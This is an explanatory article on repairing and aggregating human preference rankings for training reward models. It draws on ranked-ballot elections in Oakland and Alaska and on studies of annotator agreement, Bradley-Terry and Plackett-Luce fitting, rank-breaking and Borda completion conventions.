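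In Oakland's 2022 election for a school board seat, officials chose the wrong setting in the counting software, which affected 235 ballots, fewer than 1% of the total. Alameda County had a clear rule that if a voter left the first rank blank, or used it for a write-in candidate who had lost, the next choice moved up. The software instead left these ballots out of the first count among the three official candidates.

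| Candidate | Votes in the faulty count | Votes under the county's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Resnick | 9,954 | 10,015 |
| Mike Hutchinson | 8,112 | 8,227 |
| Pecolia Manigo | 8,153 | 8,190 |

The faulty count eliminated Hutchinson, and Resnick then beat Manigo. The county's rule would have eliminated Manigo first, and Hutchinson would then have beaten Resnick 12,421 to 12,165. Resnick had already taken office when the county announced the mistake on December 28. He resigned, and Hutchinson took the seat in March 2023.

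McCune found that Hutchinson would have won under any American office's rules for skips and overvotes. The county mistakenly ran software that did not apply the county's own rule. McCune also gives six differently marked ballots that the county should read as "A first, B second", three of them with a blank first rank. Running ballots like these through the software and checking the first-round totals would probably have exposed the wrong setting. Developers can test their label-processing code the same way, using a few mismarked rankings whose correct reading they already know.

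### How often annotators agree

Most annotation forms prevent overvotes and skips, so they produce few visible errors. Researchers look for hidden errors by asking several people the same question or asking one person twice.

Agreement between people varies from project to project. *TaP (2025)* reports about 80% agreement when people choose between two responses. Earlier work reported 60% to 75%, including 72.6% for InstructGPT.

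The treatment of ties can greatly change an agreement rate. In *Distill, Debate, Discover (2026)*, human judges gave the same verdict in only 44.0% of comparisons, but they contradicted each other in only 10%. In the remaining 46%, one judge called a tie and the other named a winner. A project that counts those cases as disagreement will report a much lower agreement rate than one that leaves them out.

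Rating scales need similar care because some agreement happens by chance. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens (2026)*, annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and 78.1% of their overall similarity ratings fell within a point of each other. Two people picking numbers at random would come that close 52% of the time. The study also used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.

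Asking people the same questions again measures how consistent each person is. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling (2026)*, participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Some people may have changed their answer to "about the same" rather than reversing their preference. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

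### Separating error from disagreement

Repeats make it possible to estimate how much of the disagreement between annotators is real. Suppose each person has a settled preference on every pair but marks the wrong response 20% of the time. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

Two people with identical tastes would also agree with each other 68% of the time. If they had opposite preferences on a quarter of the pairs, the rate would fall to

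0.75 × 68% + 0.25 × 32% = 59%

A developer who saw only the 59% agreement rate could not tell how much of the disagreement came from mistakes. If they also knew that each person repeats 68% of their own answers, they could calculate that the two people's actual preferences differ on about a quarter of the pairs. The calculation ignores ties and assumes that people do not remember their first answers. Remembering them would make annotators look more reliable than they are, which is a reason to leave several days between the two sessions.

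Another test is to look for cycles, where a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) applied this test to language models that judged long answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a cycle rate of 2.0% for one set of GPT-4o judgments. People produce cycles too, but an AI judge's rate does not show how often people do.

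The 20% error rate gives a rough estimate for people. If someone's true order is A, B, C, a cycle appears when they get only the comparison of A and C wrong, or only the other two:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%

An annotator who chose at random between each pair of three responses would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The rate for careful annotators is probably below 16%, because the best and worst of three responses are usually the easiest to tell apart. To measure the rate, a developer has to have the same person compare all three pairs. Asking for a ranking instead would hide any inconsistency, because a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

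Carelessness is only one cause of cycles. *ELSPR (2025)*, a study of AI judges that also draws on human perception, points to responses that are almost equally good and to responses with different strengths, such as rigor in one and vividness in another. A judge who switches between criteria can produce a cycle even with a reason for every choice. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences (2026)* attributes some of language models' cycles to a mixture of several orderings, each internally consistent.

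Oakland's ballots show the same effect among voters. No ballot contained a cycle, but a majority preferred Manigo to Hutchinson (11,370 to 11,322), another preferred Hutchinson to Resnick, and a third preferred Resnick to Manigo (12,352 to 11,753). A cycle in pooled labels is therefore poor evidence that any annotator made a mistake. Developers should look for cycles within one person's answers and then ask about the same pairs again. If the cycle comes back, conflicting criteria are a more likely cause than a careless mistake.

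Response times are harder to interpret. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) treats a quick answer as a sign of a strong preference. It compares times only within groups, such as one annotator's answers, because some people work faster than others. But a quick answer can also come from someone who did not read the responses, so speed alone is a weak reason to delete a label.

Check items catch inattention more directly. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* saw some pairs of identical responses, which an attentive person should rate as identical. *LLMAdBench (2026)*, a study of advertising in chatbot answers, included a question with a verifiable answer. The study also split the remaining judgments randomly into halves, and the preferences estimated from the two halves had a reliability of about 0.97. Averages can thus be very stable even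 if individual answers are noisy. They can be just as stable if the annotators belong to two camps, since each half will contain a similar mix of both.

### When a label can be wrong

In an election, the law gives voters the authority to choose, so a valid ballot is correct by definition, even if the voter misread a name. Officials only have to decide what the marks mean. As Parry and Kidd write, "we should not be in the business of second guessing voter intent."

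Before developers can adopt that principle for a labeling project, they have to decide what role its annotators play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to review. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

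If annotators stand in for the developers, a label is wrong whenever the developers would have chosen differently, and the developers can overrule it. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. If the question is factual, a label can be wrong regardless of what anyone prefers, and high agreement between qualified annotators is some evidence that they are right.

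Neither test suits annotators who represent a community. The developer may need to measure their disagreement, so removing people who disagree with the majority or with the developer would bias the sample. Annotators with authority to decide are the most like voters. The developer can correct a slip that the annotator confirms, or exclude someone who did not read the responses, but has no grounds for replacing a considered answer.

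Many developers mix these roles without saying so. InstructGPT's annotators had to judge whether responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whether they should apply company policy, their own views or the community's. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain low agreement, and recommends splitting the task into separate questions. If annotators judged accuracy apart from tone, the developer could correct factual errors without changing anyone's preferences.

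### A repair procedure

Developers can decide in advance how to handle mistaken rankings, as election offices do. They can also ask annotators what they meant, which election offices can't do with voters because ballots are secret.

1. Save every original submission and never overwrite it. Keep the annotator's ID, the date, the time taken, the order in which the responses appeared and the version of the instructions.
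2. Write a rule for each marking error before looking at its effect on the results. If possible, have the form query a gap, a repeat or a tie immediately. If nobody can ask the annotator, close single gaps, use the highest of several ranks, and leave the order of two responses at the same rank open.
3. Include check items and some repeated pairs, with the responses in reverse order the second time. Decide in advance how many failures will lead to exclusion.
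4. Correct a considered answer only if the question has a standard outside the annotator. Someone who knows that standard should make the correction and give a reason.
5. Log each change with the original answer, the rule, the new answer, the date and the person or program responsible.

The main columns of such a log might look like this:

| Original ranking | Reason for the change | Ranking after repair |
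|---|---|---|
| A, blank, B | Single gap | A, B |
| A, A, B | Repeated response | A, B |
| A, B and C together, D | Annotator confirmed a tie | A, B = C, D |
| B, A, C | Annotator failed the check items | Excluded, original kept |

Exclusions deserve the closest review because they can remove a lot of data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of its 972 main judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other irregularities. A developer with a complete log can compare exclusion rates between groups of annotators and rebuild the dataset under a different rule to see how many pairs change.

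## How rankings become a reward model

Developers often turn rankings into a reward model by splitting each ranking into pairs and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to them, as if a different person had judged each pair. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT.

Both steps affect the result. The fit settles how conflicting records combine, and the conversion settles how much each person's ranking counts.

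### Why the fit behaves like a Borda count

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. A majority puts blue first, but the Borda count gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2.

A Bradley-Terry fit to the same rankings also puts red first. With green's score set to 0, red gets about 1.55 and blue about 1.24. These scores imply the following probabilities:

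| Comparison | People who prefer the first color | Probability from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 57.6% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82.4% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 77.6% |

The fit misses all three percentages and predicts the wrong winner for red against blue, but it matches each color's average. Red wins 40% of its comparisons with blue and 100% of those with green, an average of 70%, and its fitted probabilities have the same average. Blue averages 60% and green 20% in both the actual and fitted percentages. Each average is the color's Borda score divided by 10, the most points a color could get from five people.

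For any set of preferences, an unrestricted fit also produces scores that rank responses by their Borda scores, a theorem that Halpern and colleagues restate. A response's Borda score here is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

The proof is short. Suppose a share p of people prefer A to another response X, and let d = r(A) − r(X) be the difference between their scores. The average loss for this pair is

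p × log(1 + exp(−d)) + (1 − p) × log(1 + exp(d))

As A's score rises, this loss changes at the rate

1 / (1 + exp(−d)) − p

which is the predicted probability that A wins minus the actual share who prefer it. When the total loss is at its lowest, a small change in A's score no longer reduces it. The differences between prediction and fact must therefore cancel out across all of A's opponents:

average share preferring A = average predicted probability that A wins

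The left side is A's Borda score. The right side is the average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(X)))) over all responses X, and it increases with r(A). If a comparison of a response with itself counts as a tie, the same increasing function applies to every response, so a response with a higher Borda score also has a higher fitted score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of averages to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work predates Bradley and Terry's. Developers often add a small penalty on large scores to keep the fit stable. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the penalized scores still follow the Borda order.

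A Borda-like rule favors responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some people love and others dislike. That may suit a general-purpose assistant, although critics of the Borda count say it rewards blandness. The rule also ignores how strongly people feel. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) illustrates this with a model that must use the same strategy for three questions. In one version of the example, strategy A is worth 1 on each of the first two questions and 0 on the third. Strategy B is worth 1 on the third question and 0 on the others, and strategy C is worth 0.9 on all three. A gets 4 Borda points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, but C has the highest total value, 2.7 against 2 for A. Zhao and colleagues prove that no method that relies on rankings alone can always avoid such losses, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

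Small gaps between scores can matter a lot once the developer trains the language model on them. In the ideal case, fine-tuning multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(β × score), up to a common factor. Red scores only about 0.3 higher than blue, but with β = 10, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of producing red instead of blue by about 21.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem describes an idealized fit with three conditions, none of which real reward models fully meet. The developer knows what share of people prefer each response in every possible pair. Each response has its own score, which can be adjusted freely. The two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution.

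Missing pairs can change the order. If nobody had compared red with green, the fit would match the two remaining percentages exactly. Blue would lead both red and green by about 0.41, so red and green would tie, even though all five people prefer red to green.

In practice, a reward model also can't set each response's score independently. It computes every score from the same parameters, which allows it to score new responses. In a crude example, the only parameter is a weight on length, and everybody likes a ten-sentence answer best, a one-sentence answer second and a two-sentence answer least. The two comparisons with the ten-sentence answer outweigh the third in the fit, so the weight is positive and the model scores the two-sentence answer above the one-sentence answer, reversing a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can happen with any number of fixed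 features and a wide range of loss functions, and they cite later work that extends it to more flexible models. Large reward models are far more flexible than the one in this example, so the proof shows that such reversals are possible but not that they are common.

The distribution of the pairs matters because an option's Borda score depends on which other options it is compared with. When red and blue are the only options, blue wins by 60% to 40%. Adding green puts red ahead, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. For a language model, the options are whatever responses the developer's generator produces.

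### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give the same answer in slightly different words. Voting theorists call such options clones, and adding them can change the winner of a Borda count. In the color example, suppose the generator produces several nearly identical reds, each of which wins half its comparisons with the others. Blue still wins 60% of its comparisons with each red. Red and blue tie when there are three copies of red, and blue leads when there are four.

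Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit is not robust to such additions, even when the new response is arbitrarily close to an existing one. To fix this, they represent responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and weight each response by the share of that space closer to it than to any other sampled response. They then multiply each pair's loss by the weights of both its responses.

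In their example, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and responses at three corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. They then add a near-duplicate of one of the responses weighted 0.375, at a distance of 0.1 from it. The original's weight falls to 0.025 and the near-duplicate gets about 0.395, so their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone. The other two weights hardly change.

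They also tested the method on responses to the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions focused on romance scored highest on average in the original data, but those focused on art did after the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted fit, the averages barely changed.

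The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but Procaccia and colleagues point out that they designed it to produce the problem and that ordinary descriptions of Paris would probably be less sharply divided. The guarantee also requires people's preferences to change gradually as responses move through the space. That is plausible when a synonym replaces a word, but much less so when one digit in a mathematical solution is wrong. Halpern and colleagues note that the developer still has to decide which responses count as close.

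Weighting stabilizes the Borda result but doesn't make the fit match the majority. If the three colors have equal weights and the copies of red split red's weight, red stays ahead of blue however many copies there are.

The theory assumes many comparisons of every pair of responses, but in practice most generated responses appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single option. Developers could also check how many distinct answers a set contains before sending it to annotators.

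### How many pairs each person contributes

A person who ranks more responses produces more pairs. If someone ranks the top *m* of *k* responses, and every ranked response counts as beating every unranked one, the conversion gives

*m*(2*k* − *m* − 1) / 2

pairs, a formula that appears in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019). For nine responses the numbers are as follows:

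| What the annotator ranks | Pairs among ranked responses only | Pairs if ranked responses also beat unranked ones |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 36 | 36 |
| The top three | 3 | 21 |
| Only the best | 0 | 8 |

If the developer compares only ranked responses, an annotator who names a single favorite has no influence. If the developer also counts ranked responses as beating unranked ones, that annotator contributes 8 pairs, while someone who ranks all nine responses contributes 36. Whether an unranked response should count as a loser depends on why the annotator stopped ranking.

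One remedy is to give each person the same total weight by dividing the loss from a ranking by its number of pairs. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, so a ranking of nine responses counted as much as a ranking of four. It also kept all the pairs from a ranking in the same training step. When it shuffled them into the rest of the data, the reward model overfitted after one pass because pairs from the same ranking are closely related.

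Giving each person equal total weight gives those who rank fewer responses more influence on each pair they judge. Suppose 40 annotators rank all nine responses and put A above B, while ten others name only B as the best. Without weights, A leads B by 40 to 10. With equal weight per person, each full ranking is split across 36 pairs and adds 1/36 to A's side, while each single choice is split across eight pairs and adds 1/8 to B's, so B leads by 1.25 to 1.11. An annotator who named only B has 4.5 times as much influence on each pair they judge as one who ranked all nine responses.

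*Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) uses a compromise for people who rank sets of different sizes. It weights each pair of responses by 1/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of responses in the set, so a full ranking has a total weight of *k*/2. A ranking of nine responses counts for 4.5 and a ranking of four counts for 2, in proportion to the number of responses each person read.

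None of these weights makes the pairs from one ranking independent, so treating the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine options as separate judgments makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) avoids the problem by using only pairs that have no option in common, which leaves four of the 36. That is reasonable for a statistical test that relies on independence, but it discards a lot of useful training data.

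### Rankings as successive choices

The Plackett-Luce model avoids splitting rankings into pairs. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: a person picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a response is its strength divided by the total strength of the responses still available. If A, B, C and D have strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the probability of the ranking A, B, C, D is

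4/8 × 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/8

With only two responses, the Plackett–Luce model is the Bradley-Terry model. It can also handle partial rankings because the multiplication can stop early. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) treats a partial ranking as a list of top choices followed by "others", with a single choice as a special case. The probability that someone ranks A first and B second and then stops is 4/8 × 2/4 = 1/4, and the probability that someone names only A is 1/2.

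This does not give everyone an equal say. Someone who ranks all nine responses makes eight choices (the last place is automatic), someone who ranks three makes three, and someone who names only a favorite makes one. The longest ranking therefore counts 8 times as much as the shortest, compared with 4.5 times for unweighted pairs. That is reasonable if everyone shares the same standard, since a longer ranking contains more evidence. But if people who write long rankings have different tastes from those who stop early, the scores will lean toward the tastes of people who write long rankings.

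The model also fails to rank the majority's first choice highest in the color example. Three of the five people put blue first, but the model fitted to their rankings gives red a 53% chance of being picked first, blue 32% and green 15%. It also assumes that the relative appeal of two options does not depend on what else is available, an assumption that fails in the example of the red and blue buses.

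### Which pairs give biased scores

Researchers call the conversion of rankings into pairs rank-breaking. They ask whether it is consistent, meaning that the fitted scores approach the true ones as the data grow. Even if Plackett-Luce describes people's choices perfectly, some ways of selecting pairs are not consistent. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. A random person then prefers A to C 80% of the time. The calculation below shows how often A beats C in the pairs that different selections keep:

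| Pairs kept from each ranking of three | A beats C |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 80% |
| First place against each of the others | 80% |
| Neighboring places only | 73% |
| First place against second only | 67% |
| First place against last only | 89% |

Keeping only the comparison between first and second place understates A's advantage over C. C reaches the top two mainly when a person likes it unusually well, so this selection removes many of the rankings in which C came last. Keeping only the comparison between first and last place overstates A's advantage because it drops the closer comparisons.

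Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues showed in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that using all pairs is consistent under Plackett-Luce, but using only pairs of neighboring places is not, unless all the options are equally strong. In a follow-up paper, *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014) found the exact rule, which is that a selection of pairs is consistent only if every place compared with any lower place is compared with all lower places.

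A top-three ranking of nine responses gives 21 pairs if each ranked response counts as beating all six unranked ones, and three pairs if the unranked responses are left out. The set of 21 satisfies this rule and the set of three does not, so leaving out the unranked responses biases the scores under Plackett-Luce.

The rule also matters when annotators name only the best and the worst of four responses. Their choices give five pairs, two of which compare a middle response with the worst one. The missing pair, between the two middle responses, breaks the rule. The bias is likely to be small. With strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the second response beats the third in 69% of the pairs kept, compared with a true figure of 67%. A developer can avoid the bias by adding up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of the two possible complete rankings, which differ only in the order of the middle responses.

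Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, weight the pairs from each choice by one over the number of options ranked below the chosen one. The first choice from nine responses produces eight pairs with a weight of 1/8 each, the second produces seven with a weight of 1/7 each, and so on. Each choice therefore counts once, as it does in the Plackett-Luce model. In simulations where each person saw 128 of 1,024 options and ranked their favorites, the weighted pairs were as accurate as a full Plackett-Luce fit, while equally weighted pairs were less accurate.

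In the simulations, when people ranked only their 16 favorites of 128 options, the errors were much larger for unpopular options than for popular ones, because unpopular options rarely made the list. When the data instead covered places spread across the whole ranking, the errors were roughly equal for all options. A developer who needs to know how bad the worst responses are should therefore not rely on top-three lists alone.

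Khetan and Oh assume that the length of each ranking is fixed in advance. That holds if every annotator must rank exactly three responses, but not if annotators can stop when they like. If where they stop depends on what they prefer, as it did for Alaskan voters in 2022, Khetan and Oh's guarantee no longer applies.

The results also depend on the shape of the randomness in people's choices. The 2014 paper proves that if this randomness follows a bell curve instead of the Plackett-Luce pattern, only the complete set of pairs from full rankings is consistent. Real preferences may fit neither pattern. If the Plackett-Luce model were correct, the all-pairs method should settle on the same scores as a direct Plackett-Luce fit. Azari Soufiani and colleagues found that it did not do so on 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and they concluded that the model fits those data poorly.

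### Learning from the best of several responses

Developers often generate N responses and have a person or an AI judge pick the best. They then form a single pair from the best response and a rejected one, which may be the worst of the set or chosen at random from the others. If people choose as Plackett-Luce describes, picking the rejected response at random introduces no bias, but using the worst one exaggerates the differences between responses, as in the last row of the table above.

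Two recent papers examine what a reward model learns from such data without assuming that the Bradley-Terry model is true. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly if, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among chosen responses to its frequency among rejected ones. For example, a response that makes up 6% of the chosen responses and 2% of the rejected ones scores log 3, or about 1.1.

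If a developer creates the chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent. The formula may then be wrong for the data, in which case fitting it gives only the closest approximation. Pairs that occur often have more weight in that approximation, so the choice of which responses to compare affects the scores as well as their precision.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, apply this approach to a judge who always picks the truly best response. If the rejected response is a fresh draw from the generator, the fitted scores put responses in the right order, but the gaps between them depend on N. When no single response is common, the gap between A and B is roughly

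(N − 1) × log(share of responses no better than A / share of responses no better than B)

Suppose A is at the 90th percentile of the generator's output and B is at the 45th. With N = 2, the gap between their scores is 0.69, which implies that A wins 67% of the time. With N = 9, the gap is 5.5, which implies that A wins more than 99% of the time, even though the judge and the two responses are the same. A large score gap in best-of-N data is therefore weak evidence that people strongly prefer one response to another.

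When the rejected response comes from the same set as the chosen one, the better response wins every time the pair appears under this perfect judge. Widening the gap between their scores therefore always improves the fit, so there is no best solution unless the scores are limited. With a limit, the results approach those for independent draws as N grows.

A larger N widens the gaps, which makes the order easier to learn from few pairs. But it also means that more of the comparisons involve the very best responses and fewer are between middling ones. In a simulation, larger values of N did better when pairs were scarce, but with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

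The advantage of a small N was less clear with real prompts. Pukdee and colleagues generated responses with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used an existing reward model as the judge. Using 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as using 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The larger N needed a quarter of the labels but twice as many responses (32,768 instead of 16,384). Small values of N never overtook large ones in this test. The researchers recommend a large N when labels are expensive and a small one when they are cheap.

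Coverage also matters when the pairs come from existing datasets. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, the same team trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs got 82.2% of the test comparisons right. The models trained on two safety-focused datasets got 74.0% and 74.8%, and the one trained on SHP got 78.4%. The safety datasets had larger score gaps than SHP but covered the test comparisons less well.

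Reducing each set to one pair makes sense if the developer has to pay for each pair separately. But when an annotator picks the best of nine responses, that one choice produces eight pairs, so keeping the other seven costs nothing extra. The rank-breaking results support keeping all eight, with a weight of 1/8 each.

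## What to do with the options a person left unranked

A top-three ranking of nine responses leaves 33 of the 36 possible pairs open. Of these, 18 pair a ranked response with an unranked one, and 15 pair two unranked responses. To use these pairs, a developer needs a completion convention, which is a rule for counting the options a person left unranked. A Borda count of incomplete ballots needs one too. Researchers have counted the same public ballots under several conventions, and their results show how much the choice of convention can matter.

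### What a gap can mean

A blank has at least three possible meanings, and each one calls for different training pairs:

| What the person meant | Ranked option against unranked option | Two unranked options |
|---|---|---|
| The unranked options are worse, in no stated order | The ranked option wins | No pair |
| The unranked options are worse, and equal to each other | The ranked option wins | A tie |
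| The person never considered the unranked options | No pair | No pair |

The third meaning applies to a voter who has never heard of some of the candidates, or an annotator who ran out of time before reading every response. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *The Borda Class*, study the first two meanings, in which every ranked option beats every unranked one. For people who have not compared their ranked options with their unranked ones, they suggest a different version of the Borda count, which gives each unranked option as many points as the lowest-ranked one.

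Some options go unranked because the form limits how many a person can rank. Minneapolis voters can rank at most three candidates, so a blank after the third choice does not show that the voter wanted to stop. The same is true when a labeling form has room for only the best three of nine responses. In that case, it is reasonable to count the other six as worse than those three, provided the annotator read all nine.

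### Three Borda conventions

*An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) compares three ways of giving points when a voter ranks only *k* of *n* candidates. Its scale gives *n* points for first place and one for last. Each place gets one point more than on the scale used earlier, but this does not change the outcome when all ballots are complete.

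| Convention | Points for the *i*-th choice | Points for each unranked candidate | Example: two ranked out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | *n* − *i* + 1 | 0 | 5, 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Modified | *k* − *i* + 1 | 0 | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Averaged | *n* − *i* + 1 | (*n* − *k* + 1) / 2 | 5, 4, 2, 2, 2 |

Under the averaged convention, the unranked candidates split the points for the remaining places equally. In the example, those places are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, so each of the three candidates gets 2.

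Only the point differences between candidates on a ballot affect the result. In the example, the voter's second choice leads each unranked candidate by four points under the untreated convention, one under the modified and two under the averaged. Adding three points to every candidate on the modified ballot gives 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, so the modified convention has the same effect as tying all the unranked candidates for third place.

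Terzopoulou and Endriss show that each convention also follows from a natural definition of the Borda score. Scoring a candidate by the number of rivals ranked below it (its victories) gives a close variant of the untreated count. Subtracting a point for every rival ranked above it (its defeats) gives the modified count, and subtracting defeats from victories gives the averaged count. On a complete ballot, a candidate's victories and defeats add up to *n* − 1, so the three definitions agree. On a short ballot they can disagree, because two unranked candidates neither beat nor lose to each other.

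Three ballots can produce three different results, depending on how the unranked options are treated. In Terzopoulou and Endriss's example, one voter ranks A first and B second, another ranks only B, and the third ranks C, D, A, then B.

| Convention | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 6 | 8 | 4 | 3 | B |
| Modified | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | A and C tie |
| Averaged | 8 | 8 | 7.5 | 6.5 | A and B tie |

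The untreated convention has an odd flaw in a race between two candidates. Ranking only one candidate already shows the voter's full order, yet it gives the favorite a two-point lead (2 to 0), while ranking both gives a one-point lead (2 to 1). In a 2018 council race in San Leandro, California, Aguilar had 11,902 first choices and Thomas had 11,358. Fox and Bruyns found that Thomas would have won the untreated count by 30,286 points to 30,226, because more of Thomas's supporters left second place blank. Starting the scale at *n* − 1 points, so that last place earns nothing, removes this flaw.

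The conventions also create different incentives for people who rank strategically, such as a reason under the untreated count to name only one favorite.

### How often the convention changes the winner

Fox and Bruyns applied five versions of the Borda count to 421 American ranked-ballot elections held between 2004 and 2023. They used the three above and two that give more weight to the top places. With six candidates, one of these two awards 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the other 16, 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1. Both use the averaged method for unranked candidates. Before counting, Fox and Bruyns removed write-in candidates, moved candidates up to fill skipped ranks, and ignored any overvoted rank and everything below it.

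All five versions elected the same candidate in 384 of the 421 elections, or about 91%, so the three completion conventions must agree in at least that many. The three versions that use averaging agreed in nearly 96%, so some of the disagreements come from the steeper points and not from the treatment of blanks.

Much of this agreement comes from 228 easy elections, in which one candidate had a majority of first choices. Fox and Bruyns's failure counts imply that the five versions disagreed in only six of them. That leaves 31 disagreements among the other 193 elections, or 16%. Responses sampled from one language model often have no clear favorite, so the 16% figure is probably the better guide for AI developers.

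Oakland's 2022 school board race belongs to the second group. It had three official candidates and a cycle of majorities, and the Borda winner depends on the convention. McCune calculated the modified scores and the zero-point scores, using a scale that starts at two points. The averaged scores lie exactly halfway between them:

| Treatment of unranked candidates | Hutchinson | Manigo | Resnick |
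|---|---|---|---|
| Modified | 29,329 | 29,190 | 28,690 |
| Averaged | 26,536 | 26,156.5 | 26,603.5 |
| Zero points | 23,743 | 23,123 | 24,517 |

Resnick had 3,740 supporters who ranked nobody else, Hutchinson had 2,327, and Manigo had 1,846. So Resnick gains the most from a rule that gives unranked candidates nothing.

Hutchinson wins under all of these conventions if the write-in candidates are included, although write-ins received only 269 first choices. Voters could rank two write-ins, which makes five candidates. A first choice is then worth four points and a second choice three, so a second choice is worth three-quarters as much as a first choice instead of half. That helps Hutchinson, who had many more second choices than Resnick. A developer who adds two poor responses to a set of three raises the relative value of a second place in the same way.

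### How a majority can disappear

Alaska's 2022 election for State House District 6 shows what a convention can do to a candidate with a clear majority. The Republican Sarah Vance faced two independents, Louis Flora and Ginger Bryant. The table combines Fox and Bruyns's ballot counts by first and second choice:

| First choice | Ranked nobody else | Vance second | Flora second | Bryant second | Total |
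|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vance | 3,907 | – | 735 | 318 | 4,960 |
| Flora | 1,708 | 382 | – | 2,118 | 4,208 |
| Bryant | 125 | 41 | 185 | – | 351 |

Vance had 52% of the 9,519 first choices, enough to win under plurality or IRV. Vance also beat Flora head-to-head by 5,001 to 4,393, counting the Bryant supporters who ranked one of them second. The other 125 voters ranked only Bryant. Vance led by 608, so Vance would still beat Flora however those 125 ballots were completed.

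The Borda count is much less secure. A ballot with two names is as good as complete here, since only one candidate remains for third place. On ballots with a second choice, a voter who puts one of the two leaders first and the other last gives a two-point lead, and a voter who ranks them next to each other gives a one-point lead. Flora's total lead over Vance on these ballots is

2 × (2,118 − 318) + (382 − 735) + (185 − 41) = 3,391 points

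Single-choice ballots favor Vance by 3,907 to 1,708, a difference of 2,199. If each one gives its candidate a lead of *w* points over the unranked candidates, Flora's overall lead is

3,391 − 2,199 × *w*

The convention sets the value of *w*:

| Convention | *w* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 3 | Vance wins by 3,206 |
| Averaged | 1.5 | Flora wins by 92.5 |
| Modified | 1 | Flora wins by 1,192 |

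The averaged totals are 20,871 for Flora and 20,778.5 for Vance. The winner changes when *w* reaches about 1.54, just above the averaged value. Fox and Bruyns classify two-name ballots as incomplete in their untreated count, which changes Vance's margin but not the winner.

To train a reward model on the same ballots, a developer would first convert them into pairs. Suppose the developer counts every ranked option as beating every unranked one and leaves out pairs in which both options are unranked. A Bradley-Terry model fit to these pairs gives Flora a score of about 1.26, Vance 1.14 and Bryant 0.

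| Comparison | Ballots for each side | First candidate's actual share | Share implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance against Flora | 5,001 to 4,393 | 53.2% | 47.1% |
| Vance against Bryant | 5,342 to 2,469 | 68.4% | 75.8% |
| Flora against Bryant | 4,943 to 669 | 88.1% | 77.8% |

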